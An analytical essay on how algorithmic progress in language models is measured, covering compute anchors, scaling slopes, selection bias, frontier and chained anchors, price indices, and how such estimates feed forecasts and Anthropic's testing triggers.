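A second model in the paper, which uses parameters instead of compute, shows how much this can matter. It estimates that, between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94%. The estimated effect of size on the log-odds of that score rose from 0.25 to 0.76 per unit of log parameters.

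The change in score is 6.2 in log-odds. If the logarithm is natural, this equals a factor of exp(6.2/0.76), or roughly 4,000, in parameters on the late slope, and a factor of tens of billions on the early slope. On MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 15% to 52%, which equals a factor of about 50 in parameters on the late slope. The early slope there is 0.00, so no increase in size would have produced this rise.

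The early figures are absurd as estimates of progress because most models then scored near the bottom of both tests. Anyone who builds a yearly anchor from a single benchmark has to check that that year's models could solve a fair share of its tasks.

### Letting the date stand for the recipe

Instead of fitting a separate line for each year, researchers can fit one equation to many years and let the level rise with time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured each model's loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text, and started from the Chinchilla formula

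L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date, so a parameter or a word of text counts for more in a later model. The anchor is the typical recipe of a chosen reference year.

The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. In the later conference version, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64 to 1.5 times a year.

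The widely quoted gain of 22,000× comes from extrapolating a similar rate, a halving every 7.8 months, from 2014 to 2023, which is about 3× a year. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with their own total for 2012 to 2023. Because their total covers two more years, comparing the totals understates the gap between the yearly rates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×.

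Their main equation also gives all recipes the same exponents. They added a term for the Transformer that lowers the loss by a fixed percentage at every scale, and got a compute saving of 6.6× at 10²² FLOP and 7.2× at 10²⁵. The LSTM experiments suggest a saving in the hundreds at 10²² FLOP. The historical data could not show whether the exponents are the same for all recipes, because versions of the equation with exponents that change over time predicted held-out models about as well.

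### Whitfill's objection

Including the date in the equation removes the bias from pooling years only if all developers have equally good recipes at any given time. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) pointed out that this assumption rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year, and worked out what happens if the assumption is false.

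To keep the algebra simple, Whitfill considered only the data term and ignored irreducible loss. Each model gets an extra term ε, which measures how much better its recipe is than the average for its date:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

Here Y is the date and Y₀ the reference year. The rate of progress is β_year/β, the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective data. Because researchers can't observe ε, the regression credits some of its effect to D. In a large sample the estimated exponent becomes

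estimated β = β × (1 + Cov(ln D, ε)/V)

where V is the variance of ln D that remains after removing its time trend. If developers with more data also have better recipes, the exponent comes out too high and the rate of progress too low. If better recipes go with less data, the rate comes out too high.

Whitfill finds both cases plausible. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with a better recipe can stay ahead without scaling up as much. In simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and as 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much recipe quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume.

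Whitfill estimated the size of the bias in the real data by comparing exponents. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the recipe fixed, but about 0.04 in the historical regression. If the true value is 0.37, the published rate of progress is about nine times too high on a log scale, so 3× a year would become 1.13× a year, and a gain of 22,000× would shrink to about 3×. Anson Ho, who also led the historical study, conceded in Epoch AI's newsletter that the assumption of equal recipes is "clearly false" and called the objection potentially devastating.

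The general point is right, but the factor of nine is probably much too large, because the two exponents come from different formulas. The experiments subtract an irreducible loss E before measuring how quickly the rest falls, while the main historical regression sets E to zero. Suppose the total loss is 3 and the part that more data can reduce is 0.3. With an exponent of 0.37, 1% more data lowers that part by 0.37% but the total by only 0.037%. A regression on the total would therefore give an exponent of about 0.04 even without selection bias.

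Leaving out E shrinks the estimated effect of time in the same proportion, so the ratio between the two hardly changes. Consistent with this, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report that including E made little difference to their halving times. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and notes that the two studies could differ for many other reasons.

A later estimate, from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, falls between the two extremes. It puts algorithmic progress at around 1.6 times a year with training data and model size held fixed. The historical estimate should be higher because it also includes the benefits of better data, so comparing the two can't show how much of the difference comes from selection bias.

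### FLOP with a year attached

Forecasters often use yearly anchors without fitting any curve. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with the brain to predict when AI would transform the economy, gave its compute requirements in 2020 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains these as the compute needed with 2020 architectures and algorithms. More recent discussions use 2025-FLOP in the same way. To compare a later training run with the requirement, a forecaster multiplies the run's actual compute by the efficiency gained since the reference year. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* calls the actual compute "physical FLOP" and the adjusted amount "effective FLOP".

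The year alone doesn't define the unit, because "2020 methods" could mean the average recipe of 2020 or the best one, which differed by a factor of six in the example above. A single exchange rate for each year is also valid only if old and new recipes have parallel curves.

The exchange rate has a large effect on forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra's report went wrong mainly by assuming algorithmic progress of 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. After five years at 30%, one operation is worth 3.7 operations in 2020 FLOP, and at 200% it is worth 243. The higher rate matches the threefold annual gain that the historical regression found. If Whitfill's factor of nine were correct, the rate would be 13% a year, and Cotra's 30% would have been too high.

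A forecast can also apply a rate from one anchor to a requirement from another. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), notes used in an updated forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, lists a rate of 2.5 to 2.8 times a year from the historical regression. That rate describes loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text up to 2023, while the forecast concerns models that can do the work of programmers.

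### The 10,000× from GPT-4 to GPT-5

The successor to that forecast, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicts when AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding. It estimates the effective compute needed by extrapolating the research organization METR's measurements of time horizons, the lengths of the programming tasks that models can complete.

In a discussion of the forecast, one of its authors said that effective compute grows 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in the forecast's model. This figure comes from the model's growth trends, not from converting the two models' benchmark scores. The releases were 2.4 years apart, so effective compute would grow about 46-fold a year. Growth of 4.5-fold a year in training compute and tenfold a year in software efficiency would give almost the same rate, 45-fold. Tenfold is also Ho's personal best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter,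 with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

The trend doesn't match the actual compute of the two models very well. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4, so software would have to supply the remaining factor of 3,200 in the 10,000-fold jump, or a factor of 29 per year. On the 2025 paper's capability scale, a 10,000-fold jump between these models requires a slope of 0.114. That is slightly below the lowest family slope and about half the pooled slope of 0.22, which gives a 120-fold jump instead.

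The difference matters less for the forecast than it might seem, because the requirement is also measured in effective compute. If the assumed software growth is too high, each tenfold rise in effective compute comes with a smaller improvement in time horizon. This raises the extrapolated requirement, but a simple projection of past trends still reaches it on the same date.

The error no longer cancels if compute growth slows. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency tenfold, compute accounts for 40% of progress on a log scale. If training compute then stopped growing and software progress continued unchanged, capabilities would improve at 60% of their former speed. With the pooled slope, software efficiency grows only 2.7-fold a year, so compute accounts for 60% of progress and capabilities would improve at only 40% of their former speed.

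## The current frontier as the anchor

A frontier anchor uses the best current training methods as the reference, while the anchors discussed so far use older ones. It suits questions about what someone could build today, such as how little training compute could reproduce last year's best model. But there is often only one model at the frontier, and outsiders rarely know how its developer's methods perform at other scales.

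### One model gives a point, not a line

If the anchor is one model with compute F₀ and score C₀, the reference curve has to pass through that point but could have any slope. Once someone supplies a slope k from elsewhere, the conversion is

compute equivalent = F₀ × exp((C − C₀)/k)

The anchor here is GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.14 units lower, so its compute equivalent is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the LLaMA 2 slope of 0.20 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the LLaMA 3.1 slope of 0.12. The choice of slope matters much more for GPT-4, which scored 1.05 units below GPT-5. Its compute equivalent is 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP with the LLaMA 2 slope and 1.0 × 10²² FLOP with the LLaMA 3.1 slope.

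A line through successive frontier models can't be used to set the slope, because it includes the gains from better methods as well as those from more compute. The line through GPT-4 and GPT-5 has a slope of about 0.92, more than five times the LLaMA average. Using it would give both models a multiplier of 1 and hide the progress in methods between them. The smaller models that a developer releases alongside its best one aren't a much better guide to the slope, since many of them are distilled from it.

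The developer can do better, because it can train small models with its current recipe and draw the curve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, says an AI company would probably use such a curve to find how much compute last year's recipe would have needed to match this year's model, then divide that by the compute this year's model took. Davidson guesses that rumors of efficiency gains of 10 times a year come from calculations of this kind. Outsiders have to take the slope from an older or smaller model family, so only the level of their frontier anchor is current.

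### The highest score and the highest multiplier

"The frontier" can also mean two different sets of models. A model can reach the capability frontier through a better recipe or through sheer compute, but only a better recipe gets it onto the efficiency frontier. Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly efficiency gain on both, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Source of the slope | Capability frontier | Efficiency frontier |
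|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |
| Average slope | 6× | 9× |

Moving to the efficiency frontier raises the central estimate by half, while changing the family can raise it more than sevenfold. The intervals are also narrower on the efficiency frontier, probably because its path is smoother rather than because the gains there are better known. A record multiplier can only rise, whereas the top scorers' multipliers go up and down.

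When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it tied with o3 for the highest score in the 2025 paper's data. GPT-5 followed about a month later, scored 0.14 units higher and used far less compute. With Epoch AI's compute estimates and a slope of 0.168, GPT-5's multiplier is about 17 times Grok 4's. Replacing Grok 4 with GPT-5 as the anchor would therefore divide every other model's multiplier by about 17. Ho and colleagues put the difference in compute at about fivefold. They warn that a careless method could turn this pair into an estimated efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million, a year.

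The efficiency frontier is the better anchor for estimating what the best known methods could do. Its weakness is that many models with very high multipliers are small. For example, using gpt-oss-120b as the reference for a run of GPT-5's size means assuming that its efficiency would hold at more than thirteen times the compute.

### From the first model to the cheapest

As a check, Ho and colleagues also measured the efficiency gain without a slope, by tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed score. They took bands of capability 0.3 units wide, found the first model in each band, and fitted a trend through the later models that set new records for low compute. The yearly gains in the ten bands ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of around 10×. They considered the method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

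In a late 2025 analysis, Aaron Scher used the same approach as the main method. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, keeping only those rated "confident" or "likely". For the capability score, Scher used the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At every fifth point on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model.

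| Score reached | Period | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | January – September 2025 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
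| 40 | January – September 2025 | 6 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | February – September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 6× | 0 |

Scher chose the weights by judgement. The weighted mean of the logarithms gives a gain of 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×, and the median gives 16×. The mean depends heavily on the score of 45, where the fitted line falls about 300-fold in under seven months. Without that score, the mean would be 25×.

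Some of the early rows also start from too much compute. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index and is the first model in the data to reach each of the four lowest scores, because weaker models lack either a score or a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 8.3 but has no compute estimate. Some developer must have reached a score of 5 with much less compute than GPT-4, so the fall measured from GPT-4 is too steep. The row for a score of 20 is less affected and gives a fall of 9× a year.

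#### Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3

A critic objected that the result came mostly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could then match them with much less compute, even if the best methods had not improved much. The critic suggested reporting two rates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

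In reply, Scher removed both models and repeated the analysis. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Gains at scores of 30, 35 and 40 were also 16× to 26× a year, although neither model was on the record lines for those scores. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but pointed out that a fall from 57× to 44× is large when it comes from essentially one model, Grok 3.

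Such models can also shift the median. When Scher included less certain compute estimates, which added Grok 4, the weighted mean hardly changed but the median rose from 16× to 70×. The line for a score of 50 then fell at a rate of 2.65 × 10¹⁶ a year.

The critic's worry can be put as a formula. Suppose the best methods improve by a factor g each year, and the first model to reach a score used w times as much compute as the best methods of its day needed. After T years the cheapest model needs w × gᵀ times less compute than the first one, which gives a measured yearly gain of

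g × w^(1/T)

If g is 6 and w is 4, the measured gain is 12× a year over two years, 24× over one year and 96× over six months. An inefficient first model therefore inflates the measured gain most over short periods, and half of Scher's rows cover less than eight months. Inefficiency can't explain everything, though. To turn a true gain of 6× into 30,000× at the score of 45, the first model would have had to use about 120 times the compute it needed. Reasoning training, distillation and tuning to the benchmarks probably also contributed.

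Scher compared two of Alibaba's models as a check. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. The newer model reasons before it answers and uses many more tokens, which makes it more expensive to run even though it is smaller. But the versions without post-training were also very close in ability, so reasoning can't account for the whole reduction in training compute.

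Whether w belongs in the estimate depends on the question. A government that wants to know how soon others will be able to copy a new capability with little compute should include it, since the first model shows how much compute the capability took at the time. It should also include distillation, which Ho and colleagues excluded from their main estimate and Scher included because later developers can learn from earlier models. Both inflate the rate if the question is how quickly methods improve at the frontier.

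Scher and the critic made similar forecasts. Scher's overall estimate was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. For a score of 65, which DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached in September 2025 with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Scher predicted that the cheapest model a year later would need about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of 13×.

### When the compute figure is wrong

Every frontier anchor needs the training compute of recent commercial models, which developers usually keep secret. In December 2026, Anthropic released some information about its own models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to a clarification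 quoted in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes post-training.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, had publicly guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In the same thread, Nesov wrote that versions 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less than 10²⁶. The new estimate uses different assumptions about the number format used in training, how fully the chips were used when running the model, and the amount of text per parameter. It also assumes 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion.

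Overstating the anchor's compute threefold makes every compute equivalent and every multiplier three times too high, but doesn't change growth rates or the order of models. If the overstated compute instead belongs to a model being measured against the anchor, that model's multiplier is three times too low. When both models come from the same developer and their estimates are off by the same factor, the error cancels out of the multiplier.

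The efficiency gain is more sensitive to an error in the newest model's compute estimate. Suppose compute equivalents grow 26-fold in a year and physical compute seems to grow 4.5-fold, so the efficiency gain is 5.8×. If the newest model's compute is overstated threefold, physical compute grew only 1.5-fold and the true gain was 17×. Measured over three years, the same error changes the yearly gain by a factor of only 1.4. The error cancels out if the older estimates were too high by the same factor, but Kaplan's statement gives no way to check whether they were.

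Errors matter most when a method selects the most efficient models. An overestimate usually keeps a model off the efficiency frontier, but an underestimate can put it there and set the whole trend. An early version of Scher's analysis found gains of about 200× a year because the database had wrong compute figures for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. If public estimates for Claude were too high or missing, some of the most efficient models of 2025 and 2026 may not appear on published efficiency frontiers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure.

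According to the same report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses some very capable models, and the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. Cutting the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, but only nine months if it improves twentyfold.

### Retesting at four times the effective compute

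Anthropic has used a frontier model as an anchor in its rules for deciding when to test for dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post about the October 2024 version of the company's safety policy, describes the rule. Anthropic would routinely check whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold since its last comprehensive assessment, and if so, it would carry out a new one.

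A fourfold increase in compute corresponds to a capability gain of k × ln 4. This is 0.28 units on the LLaMA 2 slope and 0.17 on the LLaMA 3.1 slope, or about 6.6 and 4.0 ECI points. With the frontier rising by 0.55 units a year, a company at the frontier would reach the threshold after about six months on the LLaMA 2 slope and less than four on the LLaMA 3.1 slope. So on the LLaMA 2 slope, the compute trigger would hardly ever come before the time limit.

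Anthropic said in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 3 Opus without reaching the fourfold threshold. The scores in the 2025 paper are consistent with this for Sonnet's June version, which is 0.14 units above Opus, or 2.0 to 3.2 times the compute depending on the LLaMA slope. The October version is 0.30 units above Opus, or 4.5 to 12 times the compute, so it would have crossed the threshold on every slope. Anthropic's own calculation may have been quite different, because the company didn't publish how it measured effective compute.

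The rule compared each new model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment, which matters when a company releases models often. If each model is 1.5 times ahead of the one before, the fourth release after an assessment is 5.1 times ahead of the assessed model and triggers a new assessment. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would never trigger one.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had separate sections for preliminary and comprehensive assessments. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, has no section on capability assessments and is organized around risk reports, which have their own provisions on scope and timing. Anthropic kept that structure in version 3.4 in July. The fourfold comparison is therefore no longer the central trigger for testing. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI welcomes the reports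 as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

### Moving the anchor every year

A frontier anchor goes out of date as soon as a better model appears. One way to keep it current is to replace it every year, measure each year's growth against the latest anchor, and multiply the results. This is called chaining. If the frontier rises from C₀ to C₁ under an anchor with slope k₁, then to C₂ under one with slope k₂, and so on, the total growth of compute equivalents is

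exp((C₁ − C₀)/k₁ + (C₂ − C₁)/k₂ + …)

If the slopes are equal, the intermediate scores cancel and the total is the same as with one anchor. Otherwise, the total depends on where the anchor switches.

The rise from GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-5 (2.65) is an example. Suppose the LLaMA 2 slope applies up to the score of GPT-4.5, 2.09, and the LLaMA 3.1 slope applies above it. The first part contributes 0.49/0.20 = 2.45 and the second 0.56/0.12 = 4.67. The total is exp(7.12), or about 1,200×. Other switching points give very different totals:

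| Anchor switches at the score of | Score | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (LLaMA 3.1 slope throughout) | 1.60 | 6,300× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1.81 | 3,100× |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 1,200× |
| o1 | 2.28 | 650× |
| o3 | 2.51 | 300× |
| GPT-5 (LLaMA 2 slope throughout) | 2.65 | 190× |

Each 0.1-unit delay in the switch lowers the total by a factor of 1.4. Reversing the order of the anchors, so that the LLaMA 3.1 slope applies below 2.09 and the LLaMA 2 slope above it, lowers the total from 1,200× to 980×.

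Switching more often doesn't by itself remove the problem, because each recipe may have its own slope, and the total then depends on which recipes were at the frontier and when. If the slope instead depended only on the score, falling smoothly from 0.20 to 0.12 as the score rose from 1.60 to 2.65, increasingly frequent switches would bring the total close to about 820×, but a single curved reference line would give the same answer.

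Chaining can also make steady growth look like acceleration. Suppose the frontier rises by a steady 0.55 units a year and the anchor changes from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.1 halfway through. Measured growth in training compute then jumps from 16-fold to 98-fold a year. If capabilities speed up at the same time, as they did in 2024, the change of slope exaggerates the acceleration. The increase from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year would look like a 3.3-fold rise in the logarithm of growth, when the actual rise is 1.96-fold.

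The frontier can also pass from one company to another. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in late 2026, in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that the acceleration of 2024 came mainly from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and they then took over the frontier. A moving anchor would therefore have switched from OpenAI's recipes to Anthropic's. If the two gain differently from compute, the switch itself would change the measured growth. An efficiency gain calculated across the switch would also include any lasting difference in efficiency between the companies.

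Errors in compute do less harm to a chain than errors in slope. If the 2025 model's compute is overstated threefold, the efficiency gain for 2025 comes out three times too low and the gain for 2026 three times too high, so the two errors cancel when the gains are multiplied. Only the compute of the first and last models affects the total. Errors in slope don't cancel, because each slope affects only one link.

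#### Improvements that depend on scale

The main argument for moving the anchor is that it removes most of the apparent progress that comes from scaling up an old discovery. If a developer keeps the same recipe and only adds compute, last year's curve predicts this year's model exactly, so the year's efficiency gain is zero. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, an LSTM reference would instead show growth of 63% a year.

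Davidson uses invented numbers to show how much of the inflation remains. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is about 3.3×. But some of this gain comes from the threefold increase in compute. If the company had trained the 2026 recipe with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 recipe would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, a gain of 2.5×. On a log scale, 3.3× overstates the gain by about a third.

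An anchor that stays in place for longer can produce a much larger error. In another of Davidson's examples, an innovation reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1.1 when developers discover it, but by a factor of 4 after they have scaled up training a thousandfold. On a log scale, the later measurement is almost 15 times the original gain. Davidson cares about this because AI systems might one day speed up AI research while compute stays nearly constant, and gains that appear only with more compute wouldn't help then. If companies update their reference curves every few months, as Davidson suspects, their figures need only a modest correction.

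The drawback of moving the anchor is that a chain counts the compute saved by each innovation only at the scale where developers adopted it. If a new architecture cuts compute by a factor of 8 at first and would cut it by a factor of 80 ten years later, the chain includes only the factor of 8. A developer who wants to know how much compute the old architecture would need today has to use the old anchor and accept the long extrapolation.

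### Base-year and chained price indices

Economists have the same choice when they measure inflation or growth. A base-year index uses the prices or quantities of one fixed year. This makes comparisons between any two years consistent, but the base becomes less relevant over time. If computers were much more expensive in the base year than they are now, the index still values today's huge output of computers at the old price, so the economy seems to grow faster than it does at recent prices. A fixed LSTM anchor has a similar effect, because it measures current models by the training compute an abandoned method would have needed to match them.

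A chained index updates its weights every year and multiplies the yearly changes. This keeps the index relevant, but the result can depend on the path prices take between the start and the end. Suppose people buy 10 units each of tea and coffee at $1 per unit. The price of tea doubles, so they switch to 2 units of tea and 18 of coffee, and then the price of tea falls back to $1. An index that weights each change by the previous year's purchases rises by 50% in the first year and falls by 9% in the second. It ends 36% higher, although both prices are back where they started.

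The parallel is limited because price statisticians observe the prices and quantities that go into each link, whereas each link of a capability chain needs a slope that perhaps nobody has measured. An error in last year's basket is smaller and easier to check than an error in the slope as large as the difference between 0.12 and 0.20.

Price indices for AI services come closer, because they have to adjust for capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with capability scores estimated from public benchmarks. One method follows each model's price from month to month and finds that prices per token fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The other estimates the price at constant capability over a series of overlapping periods, joins the estimates together, and finds a fall of about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%. The first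 method misses most of the improvement because existing models rarely change their prices, and most of the improvement comes when a new model offers more capability for a similar price.

Zhu also tested how much the result depends on the capability scale. Leaving out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data barely changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But under two of the three ways of handling measurement error, leaving them out cut the contribution of rising capability to about half. The conversion to compute is vulnerable to the same problem because it relies on the distances between scores. If those distances shrink by half and the slope stays the same, a gap that converted to 100× more compute converts to only 10× more.

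### Whether recipe gains compound

Chaining multiplies the gains of different years, but Nesov has argued that this doesn't make sense for most improvements in methods. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, its total harvest hasn't risen a thousandfold. Similarly, Nesov argues, many improvements help only the models of their time. Better filtering of training data may stop helping once models are large enough to need all the text available, and post-training data that raises scores on current tests may be irrelevant to later ones.

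Gains at a fixed score compound. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls sixfold in one year and sixfold in the next, it has fallen 36-fold. Scher's data suggest that large gains continued for more than two years. At a score of 20, just below GPT-4's, the fitted line falls by a factor of about 150 between March 2023 and July 2025. Distillation and tuning to benchmarks may account for part of that drop, but the newer models did reach the old score.

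Nesov's objection applies when each year's gain is measured at a different score, as it is in a chain that follows the frontier. The first year's gain may be sixfold at GPT-4's level but only twofold at GPT-5's. If so, multiplying the sixfold gain by the next year's gain overstates how much better the new methods are at either level.

As evidence, Nesov cites a comparison in the paper that introduced the Mamba architecture, in which a modern Transformer needed about a fifth as much compute as the original design from six years earlier. That is a gain of 1.3× a year, far below the usual estimates of 3× or 4×. The comparison holds the training data fixed and leaves out mixture-of-experts models and post-training, so it covers only part of the progress in those years. Another commenter replied with pairs of older and newer published models, and two of the pairs showed gains of around 4× a year.

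Measured savings can also overlap, as they did for the four Transformer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Other savings are temporary. Nesov mentions that the report on OLMo 2, an open model, shows an apparent twofold saving, which disappeared when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end of training, as they would for any finished model.

The claim that gains don't compound is therefore too strong, but the doubt about multiplying them across a moving frontier is justified. To find out how much of the multiplied gain is real, a developer would have to train a recipe from several years ago at current scale and compare it directly with the new one. Davidson's proposal would take less compute: companies would publish how each year's methods perform when trained with the previous year's compute. Those figures would separate the effect of new ideas from that of added scale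 one year at a time, but they wouldn't show how much of an old gain remains at today's frontier.

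## Scores the reference models never reached

As an anchor ages, the newest scores lie further above those of its own models. In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, the four LLaMA 2 models score between 95 and 114 ECI points, and GPT-5 scores 150. The 36-point gap between GPT-5 and the best LLaMA 2 model is nearly twice the spread of the whole family, so converting GPT-5's score with this anchor requires extending the line well past the anchor's highest score.

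### How far the line has to go

The largest LLaMA 2 model was trained with 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times as much as the smallest. Ho and colleagues found a slope for the family of 4.8 ECI points per e-fold increase in compute. At that slope, a gain of 36 points takes 1,800 times as much compute, so GPT-5's compute equivalent is 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The slope that fits the December 2025 scores, 7.0 points, gives a factor of 170 and a compute equivalent of 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both estimates extrapolate two or three powers of ten in compute beyond four models that span only one.

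Using a newer family doesn't necessarily shorten the extrapolation. The best LLaMA 3.1 model took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has 128 points, only 22 below GPT-5. But the family gains just 2.9 points per e-fold increase in compute, so those 22 points correspond to a factor of 2,200. That puts GPT-5's compute equivalent at 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 50 times the higher LLaMA 2 figure. Taken literally, this means Meta's newer recipe would need far more compute than its older one to match GPT-5.

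It is more likely that at least one of the lines doesn't stay straight. At 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the LLaMA 2 line predicts a score of 132 with the lower slope and 140 with the higher one. Meta used that much compute with the newer recipe and got 128. If the newer recipe is at least as good as the old one at that scale, the LLaMA 2 line is 4 to 12 points too high after a 43-fold extension in compute. Four points could be measurement error, but twelve would be harder to explain that way, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for one model, o1-mini, is five points wide.

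### A curve with a ceiling

A straight line reaches every score eventually, so it always yields a compute equivalent. Epoch AI points out that the true relation might instead show diminishing returns even to the logarithm of compute. In the extreme case the curve approaches a highest score M that the recipe can never pass:

C = M − (M − C₀) × (F/F₀)^(−γ)

Here F₀ and C₀ are the compute and score of the anchor's best model, and γ sets how quickly the remaining gap closes. Solving for compute gives

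compute equivalent = F₀ × ((M − C₀)/(M − C))^(1/γ)

As C approaches M, the denominator goes to zero and the compute equivalent grows without limit. Above M the equation has no solution.

Suppose LLaMA 2's ceiling is 154 points and γ is 0.12. Nobody has measured either number, but these values give the curve the same height and slope as the straight line at the largest LLaMA 2 model. The table shows the compute needed as a multiple of that model's.

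| Score | Straight line | Ceiling at 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 126 (GPT-4) | 12× | 20× |
| 140 | 230× | 6,300× |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 1,800× | 215,000,000× |
| 153 | 3,400× | 22,000,000,000,000× |
| 154 | 4,200× | None |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 270,000× | None |

The curve and the straight line are never more than 1.7 points apart within LLaMA 2's range of compute, so four models with errors of a few points each aren't enough to tell which is right. Yet the two give compute equivalents for GPT-5 that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Small score errors near the ceiling also matter much more on the curve, where one extra point for GPT-5 multiplies its compute equivalent by 11, compared with 1.23 on the straight line.

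LLaMA 2 has a ceiling of this kind if its recipe includes the amount of training text, which was 2 trillion tokens for every model size. Under the Chinchilla formula, a larger network can remove the loss that comes from having too few parameters, but not the loss that comes from having too little text. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, the largest LLaMA 2 model has a reducible loss of 0.23, and no network trained on 2 trillion tokens could get below 0.15. A recipe that adds text as well as parameters reaches 0.15 with about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than GPT-4 used.

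Extending the LLaMA 2 line to GPT-5 requires an assumption about how training data grows with compute. Spending 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the original 2 trillion tokens would require a model with about 125 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with 3.6 trillion parameters on 71 trillion tokens. Only the second approach has much chance of staying near the line, but Meta didn't scale the LLaMA 2 models that way.

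### When no amount of compute would be enough

Some limits on LLaMA 2's scores don't depend on how the curve is drawn. LLaMA 2 accepts only text, and at most about 4,000 tokens at once. The benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used include tests with images and video, as well as Fiction.LiveBench, a test of understanding long stories that they scored at a length of 16,000 tokens. More training compute would not let a LLaMA 2 model process an image or take in a 16,000-token story at once. The index doesn't reflect this limit, because it estimates a model's capability from whichever benchmarks the model has taken.

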